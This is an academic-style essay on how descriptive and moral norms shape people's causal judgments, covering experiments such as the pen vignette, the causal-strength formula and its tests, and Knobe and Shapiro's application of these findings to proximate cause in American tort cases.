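*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) introduced a story that many later studies reuse. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

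The receptionist's problem depended on both acts. Participants rated, from −3 to +3, how much they agreed that the professor caused the problem and that the assistant did. On average, they agreed about the professor (2.2) and disagreed about the assistant (−1.2). The difference was statistically significant (t(17) = 5.5), but only 18 people took part, so the study gives a poor estimate of the effect's usual size.

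Knobe and Fraser designed the story to test the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that wrongful acts might seem more causal only because they are unusual. Professors in the story's department routinely take pens, so a purely descriptive norm can't explain why people singled out Professor Smith.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a later version of the story in which professors are also allowed to take pens. Participants were then significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In a version by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby, professors always take pens and assistants never do, so the assistant is the one acting unusually. People still tended to blame the shortage on the professor. Another study found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also made opposing causal judgments about those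 who carried out the acts.

The word "problem" may encourage participants to look for someone at fault. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) includes a story without the word. A company's mainframe crashes if two people log in at once, so the company allows logins only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in from the ground floor just as Jane logs in from the second floor, and neither knows about the other. People were significantly more likely to say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did.

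People's judgments about omissions seem to follow the same pattern. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) use norms to explain why people pick out one person's failure to water a plant as a cause, and not everyone else's, much as Halpern and Hitchcock did with a normality ranking.

### One idea of "normal" or two

Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found that people's ordinary idea of what is normal combines frequency and rules, so these results may not come from two separate habits of mind. They asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. For example, if people watch more television than they should, the amount considered normal is somewhat less than they actually watch.

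Icard and colleagues use a single notion of normality, in which an event is abnormal to the extent that it violates a descriptive or prescriptive norm. They don't say how much weight each kind of norm gets. They combine the two mainly because both change causal judgments in the same ways, including in some less obvious cases.

### How one factor's abnormality affects another

People sometimes rate a factor as less of a cause because something else was abnormal. Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) called this supersession and tested it with a board game. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. He needs heads to win, and the dice must also total more than 2 in one version (a 35 in 36 chance) and more than 11 in the other (a 1 in 36 chance). He gets heads and a 12 in both versions, so he wins. People gave the coin flip less credit for his win when the roll he needed was improbable,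 though the coin mattered just as much in both versions.

Rule-breaking has the same effect. In another story, a motion detector goes off if two people are in a room at once, and Suzy and Billy come in together. People rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there. In a third story, one man buys one of a pair of bookends, and another man gets the other, either honestly or by stealing it. People rated the buyer as less of a cause of the pair ending up together when the other man was a thief.

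Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds by normality can explain the change in the buyer's rating. The witness for the buyer's act is a world in which he buys nothing and the other man still steals, which is less normal than a world in which the other man acts honestly. The wish to hold someone responsible for a harm can't explain the change, because the completed pair of bookends harms nobody.

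Supersession disappeared when either factor alone would have been enough. If Alex wins with heads *or* a high roll, the improbability of the roll doesn't affect how strongly people rate the coin flip as a cause. Likewise, if one person is enough to set off the detector, Billy's trespass doesn't affect how strongly they rate Suzy as a cause.

### A formula for causal strength

To explain all of these patterns together, Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge whether C caused E by imagining a series of alternatives. Each time, they imagine C either present or absent, and they imagine the more normal possibility more often. If they imagine C absent, they keep the other facts as they were and ask whether E would have failed to happen. This tests whether C was necessary. If they imagine C present, they let the other facts vary and ask whether E would still have happened, which tests whether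 C was sufficient. The strength of C as a cause is the proportion of these tests that it passes in the long run:

strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

P(C present) is how readily people imagine C happening. It is higher if C is frequent, and also if C ought to happen.

Suppose first that E needs both C and a second factor A, so that E = min(C, A), as in the damp forest. Both actually happened. C was necessary, because without it E would not have happened, so necessity is 1. C is sufficient only when A is present too, so sufficiency is P(A). The formula becomes

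strength = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A)

If both factors are normal, with P(C) = P(A) = 0.9, the strength of C is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Now make A abnormal, with P(A) = 0.1. The strength of C drops to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is supersession. The four combinations are:

| | A normal, P(A) = 0.9 | A abnormal, P(A) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| C normal, P(C) = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| C abnormal, P(C) = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

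In each column, C is stronger when it is abnormal. Icard and colleagues call this effect abnormal inflation, and the professor's case is an example.

The formula also counts oxygen as a cause of a fire, but a very weak one. Suppose that a fire needs both a match and oxygen, and that P(match) = 0.01 and P(oxygen) = 0.99. The match then has a strength of 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and the oxygen has a strength of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. When an outcome depends on one factor alone, as the rock's warmth depends on the sun, necessity and sufficiency are both 1, so the strength is 1 however normal the sunshine is. Halpern and Hitchcock's extra clause implied that ordinary sunshine doesn't cause the warmth, and the formula avoids that result.

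Now suppose that either factor is enough, so that E = max(C, A), as in the dry forest. If both happened, C was not necessary, because A would have produced E anyway. But C was certainly sufficient. So

strength = (1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C)

The formula no longer contains A, which explains why supersession disappears in these cases. But strength now equals P(C), so the formula also predicts, surprisingly, that an abnormal factor should be *less* of a cause than a normal one. In the dry forest, people should rate the arsonist as less of a cause because arson is a crime.

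### Testing the surprising prediction

Icard and colleagues tested this prediction, which they call abnormal deflation, with 480 American online workers in each of two experiments. The first used rules and the second used frequencies, with four stories in each. One of the first experiment's stories was the motion detector, but participants now rated Billy, who either broke a norm or didn't. Each person read a single version and rated "Billy caused the motion detector to go off", or the equivalent, from 1 to 7. After excluding people who misremembered the story, the researchers had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The average ratings were:

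| Kind of norm | What the outcome required | Factor broke the norm | Factor followed the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules | either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequencies | both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequencies | either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Breaking a norm raised the causal rating when the outcome required both factors and lowered it when either was enough. Both effects are statistically significant, though each is less than one point on a seven-point scale.

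This is good evidence for the formula, because nobody seems to have predicted the reversal before. Halpern and Hitchcock's grading doesn't produce it. When either Billy or Suzy alone can set off the detector, the only witness for either of them is a world in which neither comes in. If Billy isn't supposed to be there, that witness becomes more normal, so if anything his grade should rise.

However, all the participants were in the United States, and Sytsma and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so these results may not hold for speakers of other languages.

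### Where the formula fits less well

The formula also predicts that inflation is much larger when the other factor is abnormal too. In the table of strengths, making C abnormal raises its strength from 0.19 to 0.91 when A is abnormal, but only from 0.91 to 0.99 when A is normal. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues set out to test predictions of this kind in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. In a 2022 paper, they reported the predicted interaction in a study of moral norms with 1,000 participants and in a study of norms of proper functioning with 3,000.

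But the formula gets one pattern in the ratings from the 2017 experiments wrong. Suppose Billy and Suzy both follow the rules and are equally normal, with P = c for each. Billy's strength is 1 − c + c² if the outcome needs both of them and c if either is enough. The difference is (1 − c)², which is never negative, so a rule-abiding Billy should be at least as strong a cause when both are needed. The average rating was instead lower when both were needed (3.37) than when either was enough (4.18). Icard and colleagues made predictions only about the effects of changing normality within one causal structure, and those predictions did well. But the formula's numbers don't directly measure how strongly people will agree that something was a cause.

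Adam Morris and colleagues (2019) varied probabilities in small steps instead of comparing only high with low. They replicated the main effects but also found patterns that existing theories, including this one, did not describe well. Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas later proposed replacing the necessity and sufficiency tests with a correlation. In their theory, people imagine possibilities that are likely and close to what actually happened, and they count C as a cause of E to the extent that C and E are correlated across those possibilities. They report that this fits both the older data and their own new experiments better than rival theories. Normality still matters in this theory because it affects which possibilities people imagine.

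Double prevention is a problem for any theory of causation based on dependence alone. Suppose Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter stops Jack. The spill depended equally on Mike and Peter, since it would not have happened if either had not acted, yet most people think Mike caused it more than Peter did. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* finds that this preference changes with how normal the events are, as newer counterfactual theories predict.

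In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose argue that three formal theories of causation aim to match what untrained people say about cases, an aim they call the "folk attribution desideratum" (FAD). The theories are Halpern and Pearl's from 2005, Halpern and Hitchcock's joint theory, and an earlier one of Hitchcock's. Livengood and his colleagues report that all three fail to match people's judgments about several variations on one simple story. They think the two theories that use normality could be repaired, but only by basing what counts as normal on who was responsible.

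### Habits and crowds

A statistical norm may concern what people generally do or what one person usually does. Sytsma and colleagues found that these two kinds of norm have quite different effects in the pen story. In their first study, 151 participants read versions in which taking pens was common or rare among assistants and among professors. How common it was made no significant difference to who participants said had caused the problem. A second study, with 183 participants, left out the rules about who may take pens and also found no significant difference.

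The third study (216 participants) varied whether the assistant, now called John, and Professor Smith each had a habit of taking pens. People judged typical behaviour more causal, rating a habitual taker as more of a cause than an occasional one. This effect could even outweigh that of the rule: when the professor broke the rule but seldom took pens, while John had permission but took them all the time, people rated John significantly higher. A fourth study (167 participants) found a similar result without mentioning the rules.

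The effect of habit remained in a fifth study, with 198 participants, after Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay from the story. The delay might have explained the earlier result, because someone with this habit had probably taken several pens by the time the receptionist needed one. In a sixth study, 760 people each read one of 16 versions that combined individual habits with group frequencies. Again, habits affected causal judgments and group frequencies did not.

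They explain this by saying that a causal claim about a person usually expresses a judgment of responsibility. "Everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse, so how common the behaviour is in the group doesn't affect the judgment. But someone who jaywalks every day seems more responsible for an accident than someone who does it once, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely.

These studies count against the simple claim that people always find unusual acts more causal, but they all use variants of one story, and in that story the habit itself uses up the pens. The responsibility view also explains little about the board game, where participants judged a coin flip. Sytsma and colleagues restrict their view to claims about people, so the coin doesn't refute it, but they need a second explanation for why an improbable dice roll changes people's judgments about the coin.

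### Blame

Kirfel and Phillips (2022) say in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* that researchers now mostly disagree about why norms affect causal judgments, rather than whether they do. Hitchcock and Knobe gave the counterfactual explanation in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They proposed that norms affect which alternatives to an event seem relevant, and that people use those alternatives to judge causes. Icard and colleagues' formula is one way to make this precise.

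The psychologist Mark Alicke argues, less flatteringly, that people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it. In his best-known experiment (1992), John is driving home too fast and has an accident. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other a vial of cocaine. People said John was more of a cause of the accident in the cocaine version. His speed was the same in both, so his reason for hurrying seems to matter only because it makes people think worse of him.

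If blame explains the pen story, people may believe the professor caused the problem because they already want to blame him. That would matter for courts. Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained* uses these experiments to interpret case law, and its argument requires the causal judgment to come before the judgment about liability.

Abnormal deflation is hard to explain on Alicke's account. When Billy's entry alone was enough to set off the detector, people who read that he had broken the rule rated him as *less* of a cause. A wish to blame him should have raised the rating, or at least not lowered it.

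Hitchcock and Knobe also described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. When both touched it, people were more inclined to say that the red wire caused the short circuit. People don't blame wires, so the norm of proper functioning must affect this judgment through something other than blame.

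Blame may still have some effect of its own. In one of Icard and colleagues' stories, where the outcome was good (a car started), the rule-breaker's rating rose by less than in the others. They suggest that people are reluctant to credit a good outcome to someone who behaved badly, and they accept that more than one process may be involved. Results from the blame theory's own experiments are mixed. *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, reports that a 2018 project failed to reproduce an effect from a paper by Alicke, David Rose and Dori Bloom.

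### What participants think the question means

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think the effect comes from an ambiguity in the question. Someone who asks whether the professor caused the problem may want to know what his act contributed, or whether he is accountable. People who take the question in the second sense will consider whether he broke a rule and whether he had an excuse, such as not knowing about the rule. In 2016, they reported five experiments that favoured this explanation over explanations based on blame or counterfactuals.

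Their position is close to that of Sytsma and colleagues, but the two positions have different consequences for Hart and Honoré. If the question is ambiguous, a clearer one would reveal a purely descriptive concept of causation. Sytsma and colleagues think the ordinary concept is itself normative, at least for human acts, so a reworded question would just be about a different concept.

Ignorance is a useful test because someone who doesn't know a rule can break it without being at fault. Kirfel and Phillips repeated twelve of the studies that had first shown effects of norm violations on causal and other judgments, and varied whether the person knew about the norm. They found that the effects depended largely on this knowledge. People are less inclined to single out the professor as the cause if he had never heard of the rule about pens, even though he still broke it.

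Defenders of the counterfactual theory can reply that an ignorant violation is less abnormal than a knowing one. Halpern and Hitchcock's scale, borrowed from criminal law, would support this reply because it ranks negligence as less atypical than malice. But the reply makes "abnormal" depend on how culpable someone was, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from one about accountability. The red wire is still the best evidence for the counterfactual side, because a wire can't know about a norm or have an excuse for violating it. Kominsky and Phillips later found similar effects for malfunctioning tools. They also found that directly changing which alternatives people considered relevant changed their causal judgments about both tools and people.

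### What the agents could foresee

Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado argue that knowledge also explains some of the effects of frequency. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, they tested the causal-strength formula against a rival theory while controlling for what the people in the story knew, which earlier studies had often neglected to do. Suppose Anna runs her machine every day and Ben runs his once a year, and the power fails if both run at once. Ben can predict that Anna's machine will be on, so he can foresee the power cut, while Anna has no reason to expect it.

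In experiments published in 2021, Kirfel and Lagnado found that people rated the agent who acted atypically as more of a cause and as better placed to foresee the outcome. When neither agent was better placed to foresee it, the difference in causal ratings disappeared. So at least some of what looks like a preference for unusual acts is a judgment about who could foresee the outcome. But a coin can't foresee anything, so the judgments about the board game still need an explanation based on probability or imagined alternatives.

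### Deliberate acts

Most of these experiments concern Hart and Honoré's principle of abnormality. The psychologist John McClure and colleagues tested the other principle with chains of events modelled on the bracken fire. People preferred to name a deliberate human act over a natural event as the cause of the fire. Summers counts experiments of this kind as support for Hart and Honoré.

In later work by the same group, people tended to name the most recent event as the cause when a chain contained only physical events, but to name an earlier event if it was a human action followed by a physical event. The causal-strength formula doesn't explain this, because it gives a deliberate act and a breeze the same strength if they have the same P(C). Giving deliberate acts a lower P(C) would only label them abnormal because they are deliberate, which didn't help the normality rankings either. Robustness,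 which some legal scholars had already suggested, may be a better explanation.

### Causal claims as useful information

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from the fact that people usually give causes in order to tell somebody something. In their main example, Bob asks his friend Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. Bob already knew that a trip to Rome would give her a tan only if it was sunny there, and that a tanning salon would do it too. Let R, S and T be 1 if she was in Rome, if it was sunny there and if she went to a salon. Her tan is then

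E = max(min(R, S), T)

Five of the eight possible combinations of R, S and T lead to a tan, and before Alice answers, Bob can't tell which of the five is true. She tells him that being in Rome was a cause of the tan, which is true in only two of the five, and it was sunny in both. Bob has therefore learned that it was sunny, although Alice never mentioned the weather. He still doesn't know whether she also went to a salon.

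A cooperative speaker chooses the answer that will tell the listener the most, given what the listener already believes. Someone who asks about a fire normally takes the oxygen for granted, so mentioning it would tell them almost nothing. Harding and colleagues argue that several known effects of norms on causal judgments follow from this reasoning, without any rule that favours abnormal causes. Their definition of "because" works with almost any account of actual causation that counts both factors as causes in a case such as the dry forest. On this view, norms influence which cause a speaker mentions, while the list of causes can remain purely descriptive.

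Some direct evidence suggests that listeners reason this way. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) gave people an explanation that named one of two factors as the cause of an outcome. Participants who knew that the outcome required both factors inferred that the named one was abnormal, while those who knew that either was enough inferred that it was normal. These inferences match abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation, so people seem to expect speakers to choose causes as participants did in the earlier experiments.

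In those earlier experiments, though, nobody needed an explanation. Participants had just read the whole story, knew that the experimenter had written it, and were rating a statement that someone else had chosen. The communication theory can account for their ratings only if people judge a causal statement by how informative it would be to someone who didn't know the facts.

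## Whether proximate cause in law follows ordinary causal judgment

American lawyers argued about how courts select causes long before psychologists ran experiments on the subject. Formalists held that whether an act is the proximate cause of a harm is a matter of fact, which a judge establishes before deciding who pays. Legal realists held that a judge first decides who should pay and then calls that person's act the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro argue that both sides got the order of these judgments wrong, and they propose a different order based on the experiments on ordinary causal judgment.

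### The air rifle

In December 1924, William Markowitz sold an air rifle to thirteen-year-old Richard Kevans, although New York law prohibited such sales to anyone under sixteen. Richard's mother demanded that Markowitz take the rifle back. When he refused, she hid it, meaning to give it back to her son when he was older. Richard found it six months later. He and a friend took turns shooting at a paper target over a hole in a cellar door, and one shot went through the hole and blinded seven-year-old Charles Henningsen in the left eye.

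Charles's father sued, and in *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), Markowitz argued that the sale was not the proximate cause of the injury. The court took its test from Joseph Beale, a formalist at Harvard, who had written that a defendant's act is too remote once its "active force has come to rest in a position of apparent safety". The court held that the force of the sale had not come to rest, and awarded $23,000.

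A formalist has reason to want a causal test here. Markowitz broke the law, but that doesn't make him answerable for everything that went wrong afterwards, so a judge needs some link between the sale and the injury before ordering him to pay. Michael Moore, a modern formalist, says that people are much more blameworthy when their wrongdoing causes serious injury than when it doesn't. If causing a harm is part of what makes someone responsible for it, a judge has to decide who caused the harm before deciding who is responsible.

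But Beale's test probably did not produce the court's answer. Nobody can check whether the force of a sale has come to rest in a hiding place. The realist Leon Green also pointed out that Beale had discussed a nearly identical case and reached the opposite result. Beale wrote that if an explosive passes into an adult's hands and a child later gets hold of it, the defendant is not the proximate cause of what the child does. The court adopted Beale's formula but did not apply it as he had, and it reached what most people would consider the fair result. Green concluded that the question in such cases is whether the defendant should be held responsible. *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts* suggests that "responsible cause" would be a better name than "proximate cause".

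Realists could also point to patterns across cases. An Illinois village that kept a dangerous excavation was liable when someone carelessly forced the plaintiff into it (1889), but an Indiana town was not liable when someone pushed the plaintiff in on purpose (1888). Judge Henry Edgerton observed that legal cause tends to reach further when the defendant acted wrongly, and less far when a later actor did.

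### Two moral judgments instead of one

Knobe and Shapiro think the dispute went wrong because both sides spoke of "moral judgment" as if there were only one kind. People can judge that an act was wrong, that someone deserves blame for an outcome, or that a court should make someone pay. The three views then look like this:

- Formalists: causal judgment → judgment of liability
- Realists: judgment of liability → causal claim
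- Knobe and Shapiro: judgment that the act was wrong → causal judgment → judgment of liability

Their argument for the third view has four premises:

1. People select causes partly by how abnormal they are, and an act can be abnormal because it is wrong.
2. The judgment that matters here is about the act itself, and not about who should answer for the outcome.
3. Judges deciding proximate cause mostly use the ordinary concept of a cause.
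4. They then use the causal judgment as a reason for or against liability.

In *Henningsen*, the judge would first notice that Markowitz was wrong to sell a thirteen-year-old an air rifle. Partly for that reason, he would see the sale as a cause of the injury, and partly because he saw it as a cause, he would conclude that Markowitz should pay.

The model isn't circular, because the judgment it starts with, that the sale was wrong, is different from the judgment of liability it ends with. The sale was wrong when Markowitz made it, before anyone was hurt, and would have been wrong even if Richard had never found the rifle. The causal judgment is also separate from the judgment of liability. In many states, members of an immediate family cannot sue each other for negligence. If a drunk husband runs over his wife in one of those states, he doesn't have to pay, but no judge would deny that his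 driving caused her injuries.

This example shows that "proximate cause" does not simply mean "liable". It is a weaker objection to a realist who says that the husband is responsible but the law protects him anyway. Knobe and Shapiro respond to that realist by asking why judges would need the doctrine of proximate cause at all. If the *Henningsen* court had wanted to disguise a moral decision, it could have said that Markowitz's duty extended to harms that happened after the mother stepped in.

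The second premise is the most vulnerable. Some experiments support it, because wrongdoing changed causal ratings even when the outcome was harmless, such as owning a pair of bookends. But if Mark Alicke is right that people exaggerate the causal role of those they already want to blame, then the judgment at the start is not so different from the one at the end. Knobe and Shapiro accept that there is very strong evidence that this sometimes happens, but deny that it explains the main effects of norms.

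### From ratings to verdicts

Participants in experiments rate causes on a scale, but a court has to decide whether or not something was a proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro use two definitions to relate the ratings to the court's decision. A later event *weakly supersedes* the defendant's act if how normal the event is makes people see it as more of a cause than the act. It *strongly supersedes* the act if it also makes the act seem less of a cause than it otherwise would.

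We can use the causal-strength formula of Icard and colleagues to predict when weak and strong supersession will happen. If the harm needed both factors, the later event's strength exceeds the act's by P(act) − P(event), where P is again how readily people imagine each one. The event is therefore the stronger cause only if it is more abnormal than the act. Making the event more abnormal also weakens the act, so weak and strong supersession always occur together in these cases.

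If either factor alone was enough to cause the outcome, the more normal one is the stronger cause, but how normal it is doesn't affect the other's strength as a cause. In such cases, weak supersession can happen, but strong supersession never does.

Knobe and Shapiro define the legal cause as whatever supersedes every other factor. This can't be quite right, because they regard Markowitz's sale and the mother's poor hiding place as roughly equally abnormal, so neither supersedes the other and neither would be a legal cause. For the cases themselves, they use a more sensible test, under which the defendant's act remains a cause unless something supersedes it.

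### The test against decided cases

They take their cases from Prosser and Keeton and consider only negligence. The treatise is realist, so they cannot be suspected of choosing a source that already favoured their model. It explains proximate cause by foreseeability, so a later event breaks the causal chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

Someone else's later carelessness usually doesn't break the causal chain. In *Matthews v. Porter* (1962), Grover Porter negligently caused a collision, and Jacqueline Matthews stopped to help his injured wife. Further up the road, another negligent driver caused an accident that sent a car sliding into Matthews. The court held that Porter was still a proximate cause of her injuries. Prosser and Keeton can call the second accident foreseeable only by stretching the word to cover almost anything that isn't abnormal. Knobe and Shapiro's explanation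 requires only that the second driver behaved no worse than Porter.

Their comparison also helps explain why a seller's liability can depend on how the parents were careless. When a child gets hold of a dangerous object and the parents carelessly fail to discover it, courts hold the seller liable. When the parents discover the object but don't hide it well enough, as in *Henningsen*, courts disagree about whether the seller is liable. This disagreement makes sense if parents who discover the object are sometimes more negligent than the seller and sometimes not.

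Rescuers, even careless ones, almost never break the chain of causation unless the attempt is "utterly foolhardy". A rescue is a good act, so only great recklessness could make it worse than the negligence that created the danger.

The medical cases perhaps support the model best. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a driver negligently broke the plaintiff's hip, and a doctor then allegedly treated it badly, but this did not break the causal chain. By contrast, the second Restatement of Torts describes a nurse who can't bear to watch an injured patient suffer and gives him a dose of morphine that she knows may kill him. In that case, the person who injured him is not a legal cause of his death.

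Hart and Honoré explained such differences without mentioning how badly anyone behaved. Ordinary negligence doesn't break the causal chain, they argued, because it isn't voluntary in their sense. But in *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918), a surgeon mistook a patient for someone else and operated on the wrong side of his groin, and the court held that this gross negligence did break the chain. Hart and Honoré said that the surgeon's negligence was so abnormal as to be contrary to human nature. Knobe and Shapiro reply that serious stupidity is part of human nature. A simpler explanation for the ruling is that gross negligence is worse behavior than ordinary negligence.

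Courts divide suicides after an injury into three groups. If the injured person was insane, the defendant is usually liable for the death. If the person was sane and the defendant was negligent, the suicide usually breaks the chain of causation. If the person was sane but the defendant had committed an intentional wrong such as blackmail, rape or torture, courts have allowed recovery. Hart and Honoré's principle can explain why sanity matters but not why the defendant's intention does.

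Knobe and Shapiro can explain both, but only by assuming that people regard a sane suicide as morally worse than a negligent injury. They cite the fact that suicide was a crime under the old common law and still carries a stigma. Many people today would reject that comparison. One could test the explanation by checking whether sane suicides break the causal chain less often as the stigma fades.

The last group of ordinary cases concerns expected harms that come about in unexpected ways. If someone neglects to clean the residue out of an oil tank and it explodes when lightning strikes it, that person is liable. But if someone leaves a chair seat on a balcony railing and another person deliberately throws it down, the first person is not liable. Knobe and Shapiro say that the lightning and the deliberate act are similarly improbable, but only the deliberate act is worse than the original negligence.

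Their explanation is too convenient. If ordinary judgment combines frequency and morality into a single idea of what is normal, a lightning strike could easily be more abnormal than a dirty tank, and should then break the chain. They also note that suicide is statistically rare (about 0.014% of Americans a year), but ignore its rarity when the person was insane. But they say an ordinary wind that spreads a fire doesn't break the chain, because winds are common. Without a rule for weighing the two kinds of norm, they can choose whichever one gives the court's answer. A stricter test would have people who don't know the outcomes rate how abnormal each act or event was, and then use the ratings to predict the decisions.

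### Cases that don't fit

Knobe and Shapiro admit that two groups of cases don't fit the model. In one, a crime does not break the causal chain even though it is far worse than the defendant's negligence. A hotel that negligently left a safe unlocked was liable when a burglar took jewellery from it. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a railway was liable after its conductor left a young woman on the tracks half a mile from her station at night and two men raped her as she walked back. The Virginia court reasoned that a defendant can't rely on an intervening wrong if the negligence consisted of exposing someone to it. The same idea appears in the English case *Reeves*, where the police had a duty to prevent the act that they blamed for the death.

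Knobe and Shapiro would rather revise the psychological account than call this a policy exception. They suggest that someone who thinks about a duty to lock a safe can hardly avoid imagining theft, since the duty exists to prevent theft. The thief's act would then no longer be an abnormal possibility that people overlook. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they say nobody has tested it yet.

In the other group, an innocent event breaks the causal chain. In *Goneau v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Saint Marie Railway Co.* (1922), a brakeman fell and was badly hurt while repairing a defective coupling, and the court held that the coupling was not the proximate cause. Courts have also excused speeding drivers who hit children running suddenly into the road. Knobe and Shapiro call these pure coincidences, because the negligence only put someone in the wrong place at the wrong time. They fall back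 on policy to explain these cases, arguing that it would be unfair to hold a wrongdoer liable for every injury that follows the wrong.

They may have given up too early. Hart and Honoré thought ordinary people would also refuse to call Smith's earlier speeding a cause of his collision with the lorry, because it hadn't made an accident more likely. If so, the law follows common sense in these cases, and the normality model leaves out part of what common sense requires of a cause.

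Knobe and Shapiro also say that when courts override the ordinary concept for policy reasons, they almost always admit it. Their example is *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad Co.* (1866), the source of the old New York rule about fires spreading to neighbouring houses. The court did warn that unlimited liability would destroy "all civilized society". But as Anthony Sebok notes in his 2021 Jotwell review of their article, the court also claimed, improbably, that it was not "natural and ordinary" for fire to spread to a neighbour's property. The court thus presented a policy decision partly as a causal finding, which is what realists said judges do.

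### Two sufficient causes

When either of two factors would have been enough to cause the outcome and both are equally abnormal, the model gives them equal causal strength. The law also treats such factors alike. In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), two speeding motorcyclists passed a horse, one on each side, and frightened it, and the court held both liable for the plaintiff's injury.

*Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Saint Marie Railway Co.* (1898) involved only one wrongful factor. A fire that the railway had negligently started merged with another of unknown origin, and together they destroyed the plaintiff's property. The Wisconsin court held that the railway was not liable because the other fire superseded its own. Most American courts have rejected this result, which seems to favor a wrongdoer, but it matches the experimental finding that people rate a rule-breaker as less of a cause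 when either factor alone would have been enough. Knobe and Shapiro count the case as evidence against the realists, who would expect judges to hold the wrongdoer responsible.

Knobe and Shapiro explain the disagreement between courts by distinguishing two kinds of supersession. Judges who follow *Cook* treat weak supersession as enough to break the causal chain, while the majority require strong supersession, which never occurs in these cases. This explanation is ingenious, but the disagreement is weak evidence for their model because the model allows either answer. It is also unclear why a fire of unknown origin should count as especially normal. And the majority's position has an obvious policy explanation, which Knobe and Shapiro mention. Courts want to deter negligence and don't want a wrongdoer to benefit from a lucky coincidence.

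### The risk rule

Sebok's main objection is that tort lawyers already have a theory of proximate cause that is neither formalist nor realist. Under the *risk rule*, which the third Restatement adopts, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Selling an air rifle to a child is wrong because the child may shoot someone, and that happened in *Henningsen*. Markowitz is therefore liable under both the risk rule and the normality model.

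Sebok tells them apart with an example in which nobody else does anything wrong. An adult negligently gives a loaded handgun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. The adult was careless because the child might fire the gun, not because guns are heavy, so under the risk rule the adult is not a proximate cause of the broken toe. But under Knobe and Shapiro's comparison, nothing supersedes the adult's negligence, because it is normal for a child to drop something. The exception for coincidences doesn't seem to exclude the adult either, since giving a child a heavy object makes a broken toe more likely.

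The risk rule also explains some of the cases that the model handles poorly. Leaving a hotel safe unlocked is careless because someone might steal from it, whereas a fall during repairs is not the risk that makes a defective coupling dangerous. The rule has more difficulty with the person pushed into the excavation. An open hole is dangerous because people can fall in, and somebody did, yet the town was not liable. A defender of the rule could limit the relevant risk to accidental falls, but then the answer depends on how we choose to describe the risk. Knobe and Shapiro's comparison between the town's negligence and the deliberate push explains the case more directly.

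Sebok thinks such cases matter less than they used to. Many courts now divide damages according to each party's share of the fault, so they no longer have to choose between a negligent defendant and a later wrongdoer. If he is right, the part of the law where the model works best is shrinking.

### What surveys can tell us about a legal concept

Knobe and Shapiro call their method experimental jurisprudence. Tobia's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2022) defines this as the use of empirical data, typically from experiments, to address questions of legal theory. Legal philosophers have long described imaginary cases and reported what "we" would say about them. Experimenters test these reports by giving such cases to a larger group of people.

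Scholars disagree about whose answers should count. Felipe Jiménez argues that someone who wants to understand a legal concept should study the judgments of legal officials, not laypeople. Tobia replies that this argument would also rule out the intuitions of most legal philosophers, who aren't officials either, and that experimenters can recruit judges. In 2017, Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde asked professional judges about a mayor who builds a highway connection without caring that it will harm the environment. The judges considered the harm more intentional when it was severe than when it was mild, much as laypeople do.

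So judges can share an ordinary way of thinking that the legal definition doesn't call for. But that study was about intention, and lawyers don't always judge as laypeople do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), people who decide whether someone broke a rule give more weight to its wording than to its purpose, and lawyers do so even more. Knobe and Shapiro's third premise, that judges use the ordinary concept of cause, therefore needs to be tested by experiments on judges' own causal judgments. Published opinions are weaker evidence because they can agree with ordinary judgments for other reasons. In *Henningsen*, for instance, a judge could have reached the same result by applying the risk rule.

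Jurors are a more direct link between lay and legal judgment. James Macleod's *Ordinary Causation* (2019), a study of statutory interpretation, examined how people eligible for jury service understand causal language. Such evidence is directly relevant when a court claims to give a statute's words their ordinary meaning, but less so to proximate cause in negligence, where judges developed the doctrine and can define its terms as they like.

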